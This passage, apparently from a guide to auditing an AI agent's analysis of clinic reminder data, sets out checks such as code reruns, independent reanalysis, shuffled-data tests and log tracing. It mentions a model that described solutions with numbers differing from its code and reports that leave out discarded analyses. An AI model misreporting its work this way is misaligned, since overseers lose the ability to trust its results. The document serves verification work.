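| Compare 59 random records with the clinics' own systems | Widespread errors in the data | A few false records, or appointments missing from the file |
| Run the code on a clean computer and compare its output with the report | Invented or altered numbers | Mistakes in the code |
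| Have another developer's model redo the analysis without seeing the first result | Many coding mistakes | Mistakes that both models make |
| Rerun the agent on data with known answers | A method that finds false effects or misses real ones | An unfair comparison in the real data |
| Have an AI reviewer trace from the agent's log to its report | Discarded analyses that the report leaves out | Anything the log did not record |
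| Have someone who knows the clinics read the report and sign it | An unfair comparison | Mistakes deep in the code |

The third check should cover every number in the report, including the settings the agent claims to have used. peralice found that Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions with slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. peralice had at first mistaken these cases for grader errors.

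For the test with known answers, the service makes 100 copies of the data and, in each, randomly shuffles which appointments are marked as reminded. Reminders can't have any effect in these copies, so at the usual 5% threshold, the agent should report a significant effect in about five of them. If it reports an effect in 30 of them, its method is unsound. The service can then take a shuffled copy, change four in every 100 appointments marked as reminded from missed to kept, and see whether the agent finds a drop of about four percentage points in missed appointments.

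Shuffling cannot reveal a problem with how the clinics chose whom to remind. Perhaps they sent texts only to patients who had confirmed their mobile number, and those patients were already more organised. A receptionist would know this, but both models could miss it because nothing in the file would show it.

If the comparison looks unfair, the service can collect better data by sending reminders to a random half of its patients for a month and counting who turns up. With about 1,300 patients in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed appointments from 18% to 14%.
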